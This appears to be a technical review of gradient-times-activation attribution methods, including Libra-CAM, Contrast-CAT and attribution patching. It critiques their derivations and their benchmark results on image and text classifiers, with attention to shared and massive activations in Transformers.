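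Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a formal test. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a constant $m$ to its inputs. To compensate, they changed the bias $b$ of each first-layer neuron with weights $w$:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The neuron computes the same value as before, so the predictions and the gradients stay the same. But the product of gradient and input now has an extra term, the gradient times $m$. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, the heatmaps changed although the network's behaviour had not. They could even choose $m$ to make the heatmap show a particular picture, such as a hand-drawn cat.

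The same thing can happen in the two-feature example. Suppose a network gives "It" the activation (0, 0) and a score of 0. If we add 5 to feature 1 of that token in every review and lower the bias of the "negative" logit by 1.5, every prediction stays the same, but the score of "It" rises to 1.5 and overtakes that of "slow".

A shared component distorts the ranking when some tokens have more of it than others, or when the gradient differs from token to token, as is normal in a Transformer. If the component and the gradient were both equal across tokens, the component would add the same amount to every score and the order would not change.

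### Common components in real Transformers

Transformer activations have large common components. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average would be 0. The average was clearly positive in every layer of BERT and GPT-2 above the input. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of randomly chosen words pointed in almost the same direction.

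Most of this similarity comes from a few of the 768 entries. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average similarity into the contributions of individual entries. In layer 11 of BERT, a single entry contributed 88% of the average similarity of 0.51. In the last layer of XLNet, another Transformer, the largest entry had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. These entries respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the text, so they differ between tokens and can therefore change a ranking.

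Sentence embeddings, single vectors that summarize a whole text, show the same pattern. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each embedding has length 1, so the average would be close to zero if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. Its length was 0.85 for the model e5-large-instruct, 0.59 for bge-base and 0.19 for MiniLM. Squaring these lengths gives the common mean's share of an embedding's squared length, about 72%, 35% and 4%.

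Ren and colleagues then removed the mean direction from the embeddings of 38 models. Classification clearly improved in 29 and clearly worsened in none, though they had deliberately added models with a large mean. In e5-large-instruct, removing the mean raised the average score over all tasks by 0.62 points. Whitening, a much stronger correction that equalizes the spread in all directions, lowered it by 5.18 points. The common mean was mostly not useful, but some of the remaining unevenness was.

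The most extreme activations occur in large language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, while the median size was about 0.2. The massive values there occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports such values in every trained Transformer examined so far, although it cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm.

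Sun, Chen and colleagues also changed these values, and the results closely match the two-feature example. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their usual mean left it at 68.94%. Gradient times activation compares the massive values with zero, and by that comparison they are vital to the model. They contribute almost nothing compared with their values in other texts, because they are nearly the same everywhere.

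AttCAT's attention weights could worsen the problem, because the tokens with massive values also attract most of the attention. Summing over layers repeats the effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive values through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block creates them and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign, so they are present in nearly all the layers that AttCAT sums.

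Large activations may damage the score less than these sizes suggest, because they hurt it only if their gradients are not correspondingly small. Timkey and van Schijndel set single entries to zero in the last layers of four models and found that the dominant entries of GPT-2 and XLNet had very little influence on the predicted words. The mismatch between size and influence was milder in BERT. Massive activations can also shrink their own gradients. Many recent models divide each vector by its length before every block, so a change to a very long vector has little effect on what the block receives. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) confirms that larger activations go with weaker gradients through the attention block. But the skip connection passes the gradient on unchanged, so the total gradient usually changes little. Most AttCAT experiments used BERT, which normalizes after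 each block instead of before it, so findings about Llama may not apply to them.

These studies measured activations and gradients, not AttCAT scores. Han and colleagues' results on other models provide only indirect evidence. On GPT-2, AttCAT did worse than raw attention on SST2, with an AOPC of 0.221 against 0.303. On IMDB it scored 0.043 in the MoRF order but 0.679 in the LeRF order, so the words it ranked lowest mattered most. A large shared component could cause this if its product with the gradient is negative and the component is larger in important words. A sign error is less likely, because AttCAT worked well for GPT-2 on the Amazon reviews, with a score of 0.541. But Llama-2 also has massive activations, and AttCAT beat raw attention on every dataset for that model, so the size of the common components alone does not predict how well AttCAT works.

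Deleting the largest entries before multiplying would not help either, because a large entry can carry the information that separates the classes. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) took models already trained for particular tasks and tried to solve those tasks with a simple threshold rule on the one entry that varied most. Compared with the full model, performance fell by 2.85% on average for GPT-2 and by 16.33% for BERT. In GPT-2, then, one outlying entry contained nearly everything needed to choose the class. Other entries may be large simply because they are large in every text, and telling the two kinds apart requires activations from more than a single review.

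## Where the subtraction comes from: Libra-CAM for images

Lee and Han published Libra-CAM, an image method, three years before Contrast-CAT. It subtracts the activations of a training image from those of the explained image and multiplies the difference by the gradient. They derive this formula from a linear approximation of the network, then add two steps that test candidate maps on the network. The derivation justifies less than it seems to, and the two added steps account for most of the improvement on ImageNet.

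### Deriving the formula

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its value and gradient at that point. Let $A$ be the explained image's activation in the last convolutional layer and $\tilde A$ some other activation, the base point. Libra-CAM explains the probability $p_c$ of the target class, whereas Grad-CAM normally explains the logit. The expansion around $A$ is

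$$p_c(\tilde A) \approx p_c(A) + \sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,\big(\tilde A_{ij}^k - A_{ij}^k\big)$$

and rearranging it gives

$$p_c(A) - p_c(\tilde A) \approx \sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,\big(A_{ij}^k - \tilde A_{ij}^k\big)$$

So the difference in probability is roughly the gradient times the difference in activation, summed over all positions and channels. Summing over the channels alone gives one score per position, and these scores form a map. For example, if a channel has the value 3 at the cat's ears in the explained image and 1 at the same position in the base point, and the gradient there is 0.1, the channel adds 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 to the score at the ears.

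Libra-CAM then uses the activation $A_r$ of a real reference image and rescales the result to a range from 0 to 1, written $\rho$:

$$I_r = \rho\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k} \odot (A^k - A_r^k)\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication. Unlike Grad-CAM, Libra-CAM does not average each channel's gradients before multiplying. This makes no difference for ResNet-50, one of the two networks Lee and Han tested. Its final layers pool each channel over all positions, much as in the networks of Zhou and colleagues, so the gradients within a channel are all equal.

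### A distant reference

A Taylor expansion is reliable only close to the starting point, and a photograph of something else is not close. Lee and Han therefore define the base point as a mixture:

$$\tilde A = A + \alpha\,(A_r - A), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The base point is almost the reference when $\alpha$ is near 1 and almost the explained image when $\alpha$ = 0.01. Their theorem states that the two sides of the approximation become equal in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

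Taken literally, this is nearly empty. Both sides go to zero, so the theorem would also hold with random numbers in place of the gradient. The gradient is special because its error shrinks faster than the difference it estimates. If $M$ bounds the curvature of $p_c$, the error is at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\,\|\tilde A - A\|^2 = \alpha^2\,\frac{M}{2}\,\|A_r - A\|^2$$

Making the step one tenth as long thus reduces the difference in probability to about a tenth and the bound on the error to a hundredth. Lee and Han print $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$ in their proof, but with $\alpha$ the bound would not shrink faster than the difference.

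The map, however, contains the full difference $A - A_r$. Lee and Han reply that $\alpha$ multiplies every score by the same factor and that rescaling removes it, so they may assume $\alpha$ to be as small as they like. The map is indeed the same for every $\alpha$, but the accuracy of the approximation depends on $\alpha$. The map correctly divides up the effect of a tiny step towards the reference, but it may be quite wrong about the effect of going all the way. A tiny step also hardly changes the probability of the target class, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer references for which that probability is low.

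An example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how large the gap can be. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Let the explained input be 2 and the reference 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated difference is zero for every step. For $\alpha$ = 0.1, the base point is 1.8 and the estimate is correct. For the whole distance, the true difference is 1, but the feature responsible for all of it is assigned an attribution of zero.

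Whether this matters in practice depends on the layers that follow. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, point out that in ResNets everything between the last convolutional layer and the logits is linear. The gradient of a logit times the activation difference therefore equals the logit difference exactly, however large the activation difference is. The softmax is still nonlinear, but with two classes it only multiplies all scores by a common factor, which rescaling removes. VGG-16, the other network in Lee and Han's tests, has a few nonlinear steps after the last convolutional layer. In a Transformer, entire layers separate most activations from the logits.

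### The conjecture about irrelevant features

The expansion works with any reference, so Lee and Han had to choose one on other grounds. They use training images to which the network gives a target-class probability below 0.0001. They conjecture, but do not prove, that subtracting the activation of such an image removes class-irrelevant features.

For one kind of feature it is certainly true. If a constant $m$ is present in the activations of every image, it cancels:

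$$(A + m) - (A_r + m) = A - A_r$$

The shift that Kindermans and colleagues used to change the heatmaps of digits would therefore not affect a Libra-CAM map if applied to these activations. This is an advantage over comparing with zero.

Features that vary between images are harder to subtract, because the reference must have the same feature in the same place. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the average probability of a class is 0.001, and a limit of 0.0001 is not very strict. A photograph of a bridge would probably qualify as a reference for "cat", but it has no fur to subtract. The network may well give a photograph of a dog, which has fur, a "cat" probability above the limit, so the rule could exclude some of the references that have the most in common with the target class.

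Libra-CAM also removes some shared features without any reference, because it uses the gradient of a probability. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that a map made from this gradient, before any ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,\big(E^c_{\text{logit}} - E^k_{\text{logit}}\big)$$

His proof covers Grad-CAM and its unaveraged version, HiResCAM, but it also works with $A - A_r$ in place of $A$. In the invented cat-and-dog example, fur raises both logits equally, so the gradient of the "cat" probability is zero on the fur channel, and the map is proportional to 4, 0, 0, 0 even before subtraction. A dog facing the other way, which spoiled the logit-based map, does not spoil this one.

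### The algorithm

Libra-CAM produces its final map in six steps:

1. Build a library that lists, for every class, the activations of training images with a probability below 0.0001 for that class. This happens once, before any explanation.
2. For a new image, compute one map $I_r$ for each reference in the list of the target class.
3. Multiply the image by each map, which darkens the regions with low scores, and run the network on the darkened images.
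4. Keep only the maps whose darkened image reaches a target-class probability at least one standard deviation above the mean. If no map does, keep them all.
5. Average the remaining maps.
6. Set all scores below a threshold to zero, trying thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and keep the threshold whose darkened image has the highest target-class probability.

Step 4 is the filter and step 6 is the threshold calibration. Lee and Han added the calibration because earlier researchers had used fixed thresholds without much justification, such as scoring only the top 15% of each map for Grad-CAM and the top 50% for Score-CAM. The whole procedure took 0.26 seconds per ImageNet image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.04 seconds for Grad-CAM and 15.2 seconds for Score-CAM.

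### What the references contribute

Lee and Han tested Libra-CAM on images that the networks had classified correctly, 10,000 from ImageNet and 1,442 from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. They multiplied each image by its map and measured how much the probability of the predicted class rose or fell. Then they plotted average rises against average falls at ten thresholds and took the area under the curve (AUC). This test is closer to LeRF than to MoRF.

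They also added the parts of Libra-CAM one at a time. The last column gives the best result among the six older methods they tested:

| Dataset and network | Formula without references | With references | With filter | With calibration | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.273 | 0.190 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.223 | 0.267 | 0.163 |
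| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.408 | 0.428 | 0.366 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.388 |

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the references add 0.007, the filter 0.044 and the calibration 0.049. With the references alone, Libra-CAM would have scored below Score-CAM there. The references also give the smallest of the three gains on ImageNet with VGG-16. They contribute relatively more on Pascal VOC, where they add more than the filter with ResNet-50. With VGG-16, the references lift the formula above the best older method on both datasets, though only by 0.002 on Pascal VOC.

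The gains from the filter and the calibration are hard to interpret because both steps select maps that give the darkened image a high class probability, and such maps also score well on the AUC. The calibration also works without subtraction. *Activation Fine-Tuning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Input Attribution* (2022), a follow-up from the same university, adds a similar threshold search to Grad-CAM and three related methods and reports large improvements. The best threshold for a given image and network was similar for all four methods.

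The references do not have this problem, because step 1 selects them without using the explained image. The smaller gain from using them is therefore cleaner evidence that subtraction helps. But it is weak evidence for the conjecture, because Lee and Han do not report a comparison with random references or with references from the target class. Subtracting any image might have helped as much. Han and colleagues later made this comparison for text.

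Lee and Han also ran a check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and the maps changed. Maps that stayed the same would have reflected something in the photograph, such as its edges, rather than what the network had learned. But passing this check isn't evidence for using the references, because other activation-based methods pass it too, according to *Activation Fine-Tuning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Input Attribution*.

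### Other methods with a baseline

Explaining a prediction by comparison with another input predates 2022. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which divides up the difference between the output and its value for a reference input. They recommend choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a blank image for handwritten digits and the usual frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

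DeepLIFT avoids the flat-gradient problem by replacing the gradient of each nonlinear step with the change in its output from the reference divided by the change in its input. In the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the input of the ReLU goes from 1 at the reference, $x$ = 0, to −1 at $x$ = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, whereas the gradient at $x$ = 2 is 0. Multiplying 0.5 by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, which is the actual change in the function.

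Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets the same answer by averaging gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 is again 1. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference in output, but they require 20 to 300 gradient computations.

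Jung and Oh applied DeepLIFT to the last convolutional layer, with zeros as the reference. Their method, LIFT-CAM, adds up the contributions within each channel and uses the total as the channel's weight in an ordinary class activation map. Libra-CAM works in the same layer but was meant to avoid this comparison with zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues had tested the product that Libra-CAM uses, gradient times difference from a reference, as a competitor to DeepLIFT. They hid short letter patterns in artificial DNA sequences and trained a network to detect them. The product sometimes gave far too much importance to weak matches, because the gradient jumped when a match passed a certain strength. On handwritten digits, however, they found that Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient times input, and concluded that flat gradients are uncommon in that task. Using a local gradient therefore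 does not always make an explanation worse.

### Attribution patching

The closest relative of the formula comes from research on the inner workings of language models. To find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour, researchers run it on two prompts, replace one component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measure the change in the output. This is activation patching. Because it takes a separate run for each component, many researchers use an estimate called attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write it as

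$$\hat I = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\!\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

where $n$ is the activation of a component, such as an attention head, and $\mathcal L$ is a measure of the behaviour. Apart from the sign, this is the Libra-CAM product: the gradient at one input times the difference between the activations of two real inputs.

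However, the two prompts usually differ by a single word, such as a name, so most of what they share lines up and cancels. A Libra-CAM reference, by contrast, is an unrelated photograph. Attribution patching also gives one number per component instead of one per position, and it doesn't rescale that number, so researchers can compare it with the true effect.

| Method | Compared with | Factor that multiplies the difference | Scores add up to the output difference |
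|---|---|---|---|
| Libra-CAM | Training images with a low class probability | Gradient at the explained input | Before rescaling, only if the later layers are linear |
| DeepLIFT | A neutral input | Ratio of differences at each nonlinear step | Yes |
| LIFT-CAM | Zero activations | As in DeepLIFT | Yes, for the channel weights |
| Integrated Gradients | A neutral input | Average gradient along the line | Yes |
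| Attribution patching | A matched prompt | Gradient at the clean prompt | Only if the later layers are linear |

These comparisons show how wrong the product can be over the full distance in a Transformer. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the estimates matched real patching only weakly in a small model ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the real effects. Yet ranking connections by these estimates recovered the known mechanisms of their test models better overall than an older method based on real patching. Inaccurate estimates can therefore still produce a useful ranking, and the ranking matters most for an attribution map.

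Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error for fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They trace most of this error to the nonlinear response of the later layers. The error also changed how components ranked. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

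Averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations, as in Integrated Gradients, sometimes fixes this. *SAGE* (2024) combines the two methods by multiplying the activation difference by the average of several gradients along that path. In Zhang and Wang's tests, averaging ten gradients per component reduced the error from 18% to 3% when GPT-2 had to pick the right name, but only from 69% to 64% when Pythia-410M had to recall facts. Kramár and colleagues suggest screening components with the estimate first, then actually patching the highest-ranked ones. Libra-CAM's filter also checks the product by running the network, but it tests whether the highlighted regions are enough for the prediction, not whether replacing their activations with the reference's would change it.

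## Contrast-CAT: subtracting references at every token and layer

Contrast-CAT applies Libra-CAM's subtraction within AttCAT's formula. It replaces each token's activation with the difference between that activation and a reference text's activation at the same position and layer. Han and colleagues tested it on all 25 combinations of five models and five datasets, and in the MoRF order it had a higher AOPC than every other method in each combination. But one of the older methods would have scored about the same as Contrast-CAT on BERT if its ranking had been reversed, and the plots that Han and colleagues offer as visual evidence would look the same even if the subtraction removed no shared features.

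### The formula

Let $A_i^l$ be the activation of token $i$ in layer $l$ of the explained text, and $R_i^l$ the activation at the same position and layer of a reference text. Contrast-CAT gives the token the score

$$I_R(x)_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^l \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{i,j}^l}\,\big(A_{i,j}^l - R_{i,j}^l\big)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for the target class and $\bar\alpha_i^l$ is the average attention weight from AttCAT. The calculation has five steps:

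1. Run the model on the text and keep the activation of every token in every layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to all these activations, which takes one backward pass.
3. Subtract the reference's activation at each position and layer.
4. Multiply each entry of the difference by its gradient and add up the products.
5. Multiply each sum by the token's attention weight and add up the layers.

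Contrast-CAT repeats steps 3 to 5 for 30 references, discards the maps that do poorly in a deletion test, and averages the rest.

Multiplying out the bracket shows how the score differs from AttCAT's:

$$I_R(x)_i = \mathrm{AttCAT}_i - \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^l \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{i,j}^l}\,R_{i,j}^l$$

Contrast-CAT subtracts the score that AttCAT would give the reference's token if that token had the gradients and attention weights of the explained text. Activations that are equal in both texts cancel, however large they are, but a small relative difference between large activations can still leave a large remainder. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, so it typically differs by about 200 between two unrelated texts, which is a thousand times the size of the median activation.

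In the two-feature example, plain CAT ranked "It" above "slow" because "It" had a large value of a feature that all reviews share. The gradients were 0.3 for the shared feature and 0.5 for negative sentiment. Now take a positive review as the reference, with the activation (5, −0.2) under "It" and (1, −2) under "slow", and leave out the attention weights:

| Token | Activation | Reference | Difference | CAT score | Score after subtraction |
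|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | (5, 0) | (5, −0.2) | (0, 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| slow | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (0, 4) | 1.3 | 2.0 |

"Slow" now clearly has the highest score. Subtracting the shared feature lowers its score by 0.3, but subtracting the reference's positive sentiment raises it by 1.0, so half of the final 2.0 comes from the reference rather than the review.

### Comparing words by position

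The example works because the reference has a similar shared feature at each token's position. Real references don't line up this way, because the formula matches tokens by position, not by meaning. One of the references for "It is very slow." is "It is a whole lot of fun", which pairs "It" with "It" and "is" with "is", but "slow" with "whole". Another begins "Great fun, full of", which pairs "It" with "Great" and "slow" with "full".

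A strongly positive word at the wrong position in the reference can distort the ranking. If "Great" had the activation (5, −5), "It" would score 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and rank above "slow", assuming that the reference under "slow" stayed the same. Averaging this map with the earlier one would give "It" 1.3 and "slow" 2.0, putting "slow" back on top, which is a reason to use several references.

Matching by position is less crude than it looks, because attention spreads information across the whole text. In the higher layers, the vector for "whole" also holds some of the positive sentiment of "fun". Matching by position also aligns components tied to a position, such as the large values at the start of a text. However, the formula does not define $R_i^l$ past the end of a short reference, so an implementation has to fill those positions somehow.

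### What the total would mean

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, criticize methods that multiply activations by gradients for lacking a clearly defined baseline and for approximating a nonlinear network by a linear function. Contrast-CAT does define a baseline, the activation $R$ of a real text, though Cui and Fan prefer an input of zeros, such as a black image. It still relies on the linear approximation.

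For a single layer without attention weights, the scores of all tokens would add up to an estimate of $f_c(x) - f_c(r)$, the difference between the class scores of the text and the reference. Han and colleagues require $f_c(r)$ to be below 0.001, which makes sense only if $f_c$ is a probability. Suppose a two-class model gives the explained text a probability of 0.99 and the reference 0.001, so the true difference is 0.989. Even if the gap between the two logits were linear in the activations, the estimate would be only 0.11, because the softmax is almost flat near 0.99.

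This error is harmless because it shrinks every token's score by the same factor, but errors from the layers in between can differ from token to token and change the ranking. BERT has eleven layers above the first one, whereas in ResNet-50 everything between Libra-CAM's activations and the softmax is linear. Cui and Fan would judge a map by the gap between its total and the output difference it should explain. Contrast-CAT's total has no corresponding output difference, because the formula weights the scores by attention and then sums them over twelve layers.

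Taking the gradient of a probability also leaves less for the subtraction to remove. As in Libra-CAM, a feature that raises all logits equally scores zero before any subtraction. That leaves the shared features that push towards one class in every text, a push that the model's biases offset. If Han and colleagues' code takes the gradient of the logit instead, as AttCAT does, the subtraction has to remove both kinds of feature.

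### What is new

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of reference activations comes from earlier work such as Libra-CAM. They describe Contrast-CAT as the first method to apply them at the token level and across several layers in Transformers that classify text.

| | AttCAT | Libra-CAM | Contrast-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives scores to | Tokens | Image positions | Tokens |
| Layers | All | Last convolutional layer | All |
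| Compares activations with | Zero | Images with a class probability below 0.0001 | Texts with a class probability below 0.001 |
| Attention weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps a map if | No filter | The highlighted regions preserve the prediction | Deleting the top tokens damages the prediction |
| Calibrates a threshold | No | Yes | No |

Libra-CAM's filter selects for maps whose highlighted regions are sufficient for the prediction, while Contrast-CAT's selects for maps whose top tokens are necessary for it. The two would differ on a review that calls a film "slow and boring", because "slow" may be sufficient for a negative verdict without being necessary.

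### Results on BERT

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues used the base version of BERT and four sets of reviews: Amazon, Yelp, SST2 and IMDB. They drew 2,000 random test texts from each set except SST2, which is smaller and which they used in full. They compared Contrast-CAT with eleven older methods. Five of these use attention, three pass relevance backwards through the network, and three use activations (CAT, AttCAT and TIS). They later added AG News, a set of news articles that the model sorts by topic.

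The table gives AOPC for both deletion orders. "Reversed baseline" multiplies attention weights by their gradients and then reverses the resulting ranking, which swaps the method's published MoRF and LeRF scores.

| Dataset | MoRF: Contrast-CAT | MoRF: best older method | MoRF: reversed baseline | LeRF: Contrast-CAT | LeRF: best older method | LeRF: reversed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
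| Amazon | 0.703 | 0.560 (TIS) | 0.707 | 0.058 | 0.078 (AttCAT) | 0.054 |
| Yelp | 0.687 | 0.494 (TIS) | 0.660 | 0.048 | 0.063 (AttCAT, TransAtt) | 0.045 |
| SST2 | 0.654 | 0.463 (TIS) | 0.681 | 0.147 | 0.205 (AttCAT) | 0.109 |
| IMDB | 0.738 | 0.644 (AttCAT) | 0.709 | 0.047 | 0.061 (TransAtt) | 0.075 |
| AG News | 0.434 | 0.354 (TIS) | 0.379 | 0.093 | 0.105 (TransAtt) | 0.084 |

Contrast-CAT outperforms the other methods, as Han and colleagues ran them, in all ten comparisons. In their abstract, they report an average improvement of 1.30 times in the MoRF order, which is the mean of the four ratios on the review datasets.

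The MoRF leads on the reviews, the smallest of which is 0.094, are too large to be due to chance. With two classes, the fall in probability on a single text lies between −0.5 and 1, so the standard error over 2,000 texts is at most 0.017. The LeRF leads are much smaller, down to 0.014 on IMDB, and Han and colleagues report no error margins for them.

The ratio of 1.30 may understate the lead on IMDB. If Han and colleagues take the plain area under the curve between deleted shares of 0.1 and 0.9, no method can score above 0.8, and none in their tables does. Contrast-CAT's 0.738 would then be 92% of the maximum and AttCAT's 0.644 would be 81%, so the ratio between them could not be much above 1.15.

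The reversed baseline is a more serious problem. It would win six of the ten comparisons, with no references, no filter and only one backward pass. The published ranking is the wrong way round on all five datasets, so a flip chosen on any one of them would have worked on the others. This answers the objection that the sign was picked after seeing the results. Running the released code with the sign flipped would show whether the reversed baseline does win those comparisons. Until someone does this, the claim that Contrast-CAT clearly outperforms all older methods on BERT is open to doubt.

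The filter is another reason to discount the MoRF results, since it selects maps by much the same test. It doesn't test the lowest-ranked tokens, so the LeRF results are more reliable evidence. Contrast-CAT still beats the unreversed methods on LeRF, though by a smaller margin.

Han and colleagues also show maps for individual SST2 reviews, highlighting only tokens that score above 0.5. For "rare birds has more than enough charm to make it memorable", Contrast-CAT highlights "enough" and "charm" most strongly, followed by "than", "make", "more" and "memorable". AttCAT highlights only "enough" and "memorable", and TIS scores "to" highest. Finding "charm" is an improvement, but Contrast-CAT's map is no sharper than AttCAT's because it highlights six of the eleven words, including "than" and "make".

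### Results on other models

Han and colleagues repeated the test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Each cell gives Contrast-CAT's AOPC in the MoRF order, then that of the best other method:

| Model | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.720 / 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.570 | 0.685 / 0.480 | 0.752 / 0.638 | 0.452 / 0.345 |
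| RoBERTa | 0.688 / 0.354 | 0.684 / 0.394 | 0.686 / 0.524 | 0.738 / 0.520 | 0.680 / 0.413 |
| GPT-2 | 0.744 / 0.541 | 0.617 / 0.186 | 0.636 / 0.303 | 0.706 / 0.163 | 0.350 / 0.176 |
| Llama-2 | 0.554 / 0.355 | 0.727 / 0.339 | 0.622 / 0.395 | 0.620 / 0.368 | 0.473 / 0.282 |

The baselines were weaker here than on BERT. Han and colleagues included only five other methods: raw attention, rollout, CAT, AttCAT and TIS. They omitted TransAtt, the best older method in the LeRF order on two of the BERT datasets, and the baseline that does so well in the reverse order. TIS does not work with GPT-2 or Llama-2. For Llama-2, raw attention and rollout have identical scores to three decimals on every dataset, which is odd for two different methods and effectively leaves three distinct baselines.

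In the LeRF order, Contrast-CAT has the best AOPC in 18 of the 20 combinations. On AG News with DistilBERT, AttCAT is slightly better (0.068 against 0.072). On Amazon with Llama-2, raw attention is better (0.217 against 0.233), and AttCAT ties with Contrast-CAT. Several of the wins are tiny, such as 0.015 against 0.016 on IMDB with DistilBERT and 0.146 against 0.150 on IMDB with Llama-2. A large lead in MoRF with almost none in LeRF is what one would expect if the filter accounted for much of Contrast-CAT's advantage. RoBERTa doesn't fit this pattern. On Amazon with RoBERTa, Contrast-CAT has a LeRF score of 0.065 against 0.191 for the best rival, so it is also much better at finding the tokens that don't matter.

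The largest improvement is on GPT-2, where Han and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.78 on the reviews. Much of it comes from competing methods that fail. On IMDB, CAT scores 0.042 in the MoRF order and 0.703 in the LeRF order, so its ranking is almost exactly backwards. If that ranking were reversed, CAT would score 0.703 in the MoRF order, close to Contrast-CAT's 0.706. The subtraction may have removed a large shared component that had reversed CAT's ranking, which would be a real success for the idea. But the filter could also have produced this result by discarding maps with backwards rankings. On Yelp, CAT scores poorly in both orders (0.177 and 0.247), so reversing its ranking would still leave it far below Contrast-CAT's 0.617.

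### The effect of the layers

Many class-activation methods use a single layer. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the field is moving towards explanations that compare classes, combine layers and work on tokens, and Contrast-CAT does all three. Han and colleagues tested it with different numbers of layers, from the penultimate layer alone to all twelve. With all twelve, the average AOPC on the four review datasets was 1.52 times as high as with the penultimate layer alone. Most of the gain came with the first three layers, and further layers added a little more.

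The average with all layers is about 0.70, so the penultimate layer alone must have scored about 0.46. AttCAT uses all layers but no references or filter, and it averages 0.53 on the same datasets. With only the penultimate layer, Contrast-CAT would do worse than this predecessor. Han and colleagues do not report how much AttCAT gains from using all layers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether subtraction makes the extra layers more useful.

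The extra layers add little computing time, because one backward pass produces the gradients for all of them. They may help because a vector in a lower layer still mostly represents its own word. But the gradient predicts the effect of a large change less accurately in a lower layer, because more nonlinear steps follow. This could be why the gains from adding layers level off.

### Later papers

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated Han and colleagues' experiments. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, cite Contrast-CAT as a method that suppresses class-irrelevant features and produces sharper explanations, but they did not test it. They compared their own method, CA-LIG, with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, a relevance method and two attention methods.

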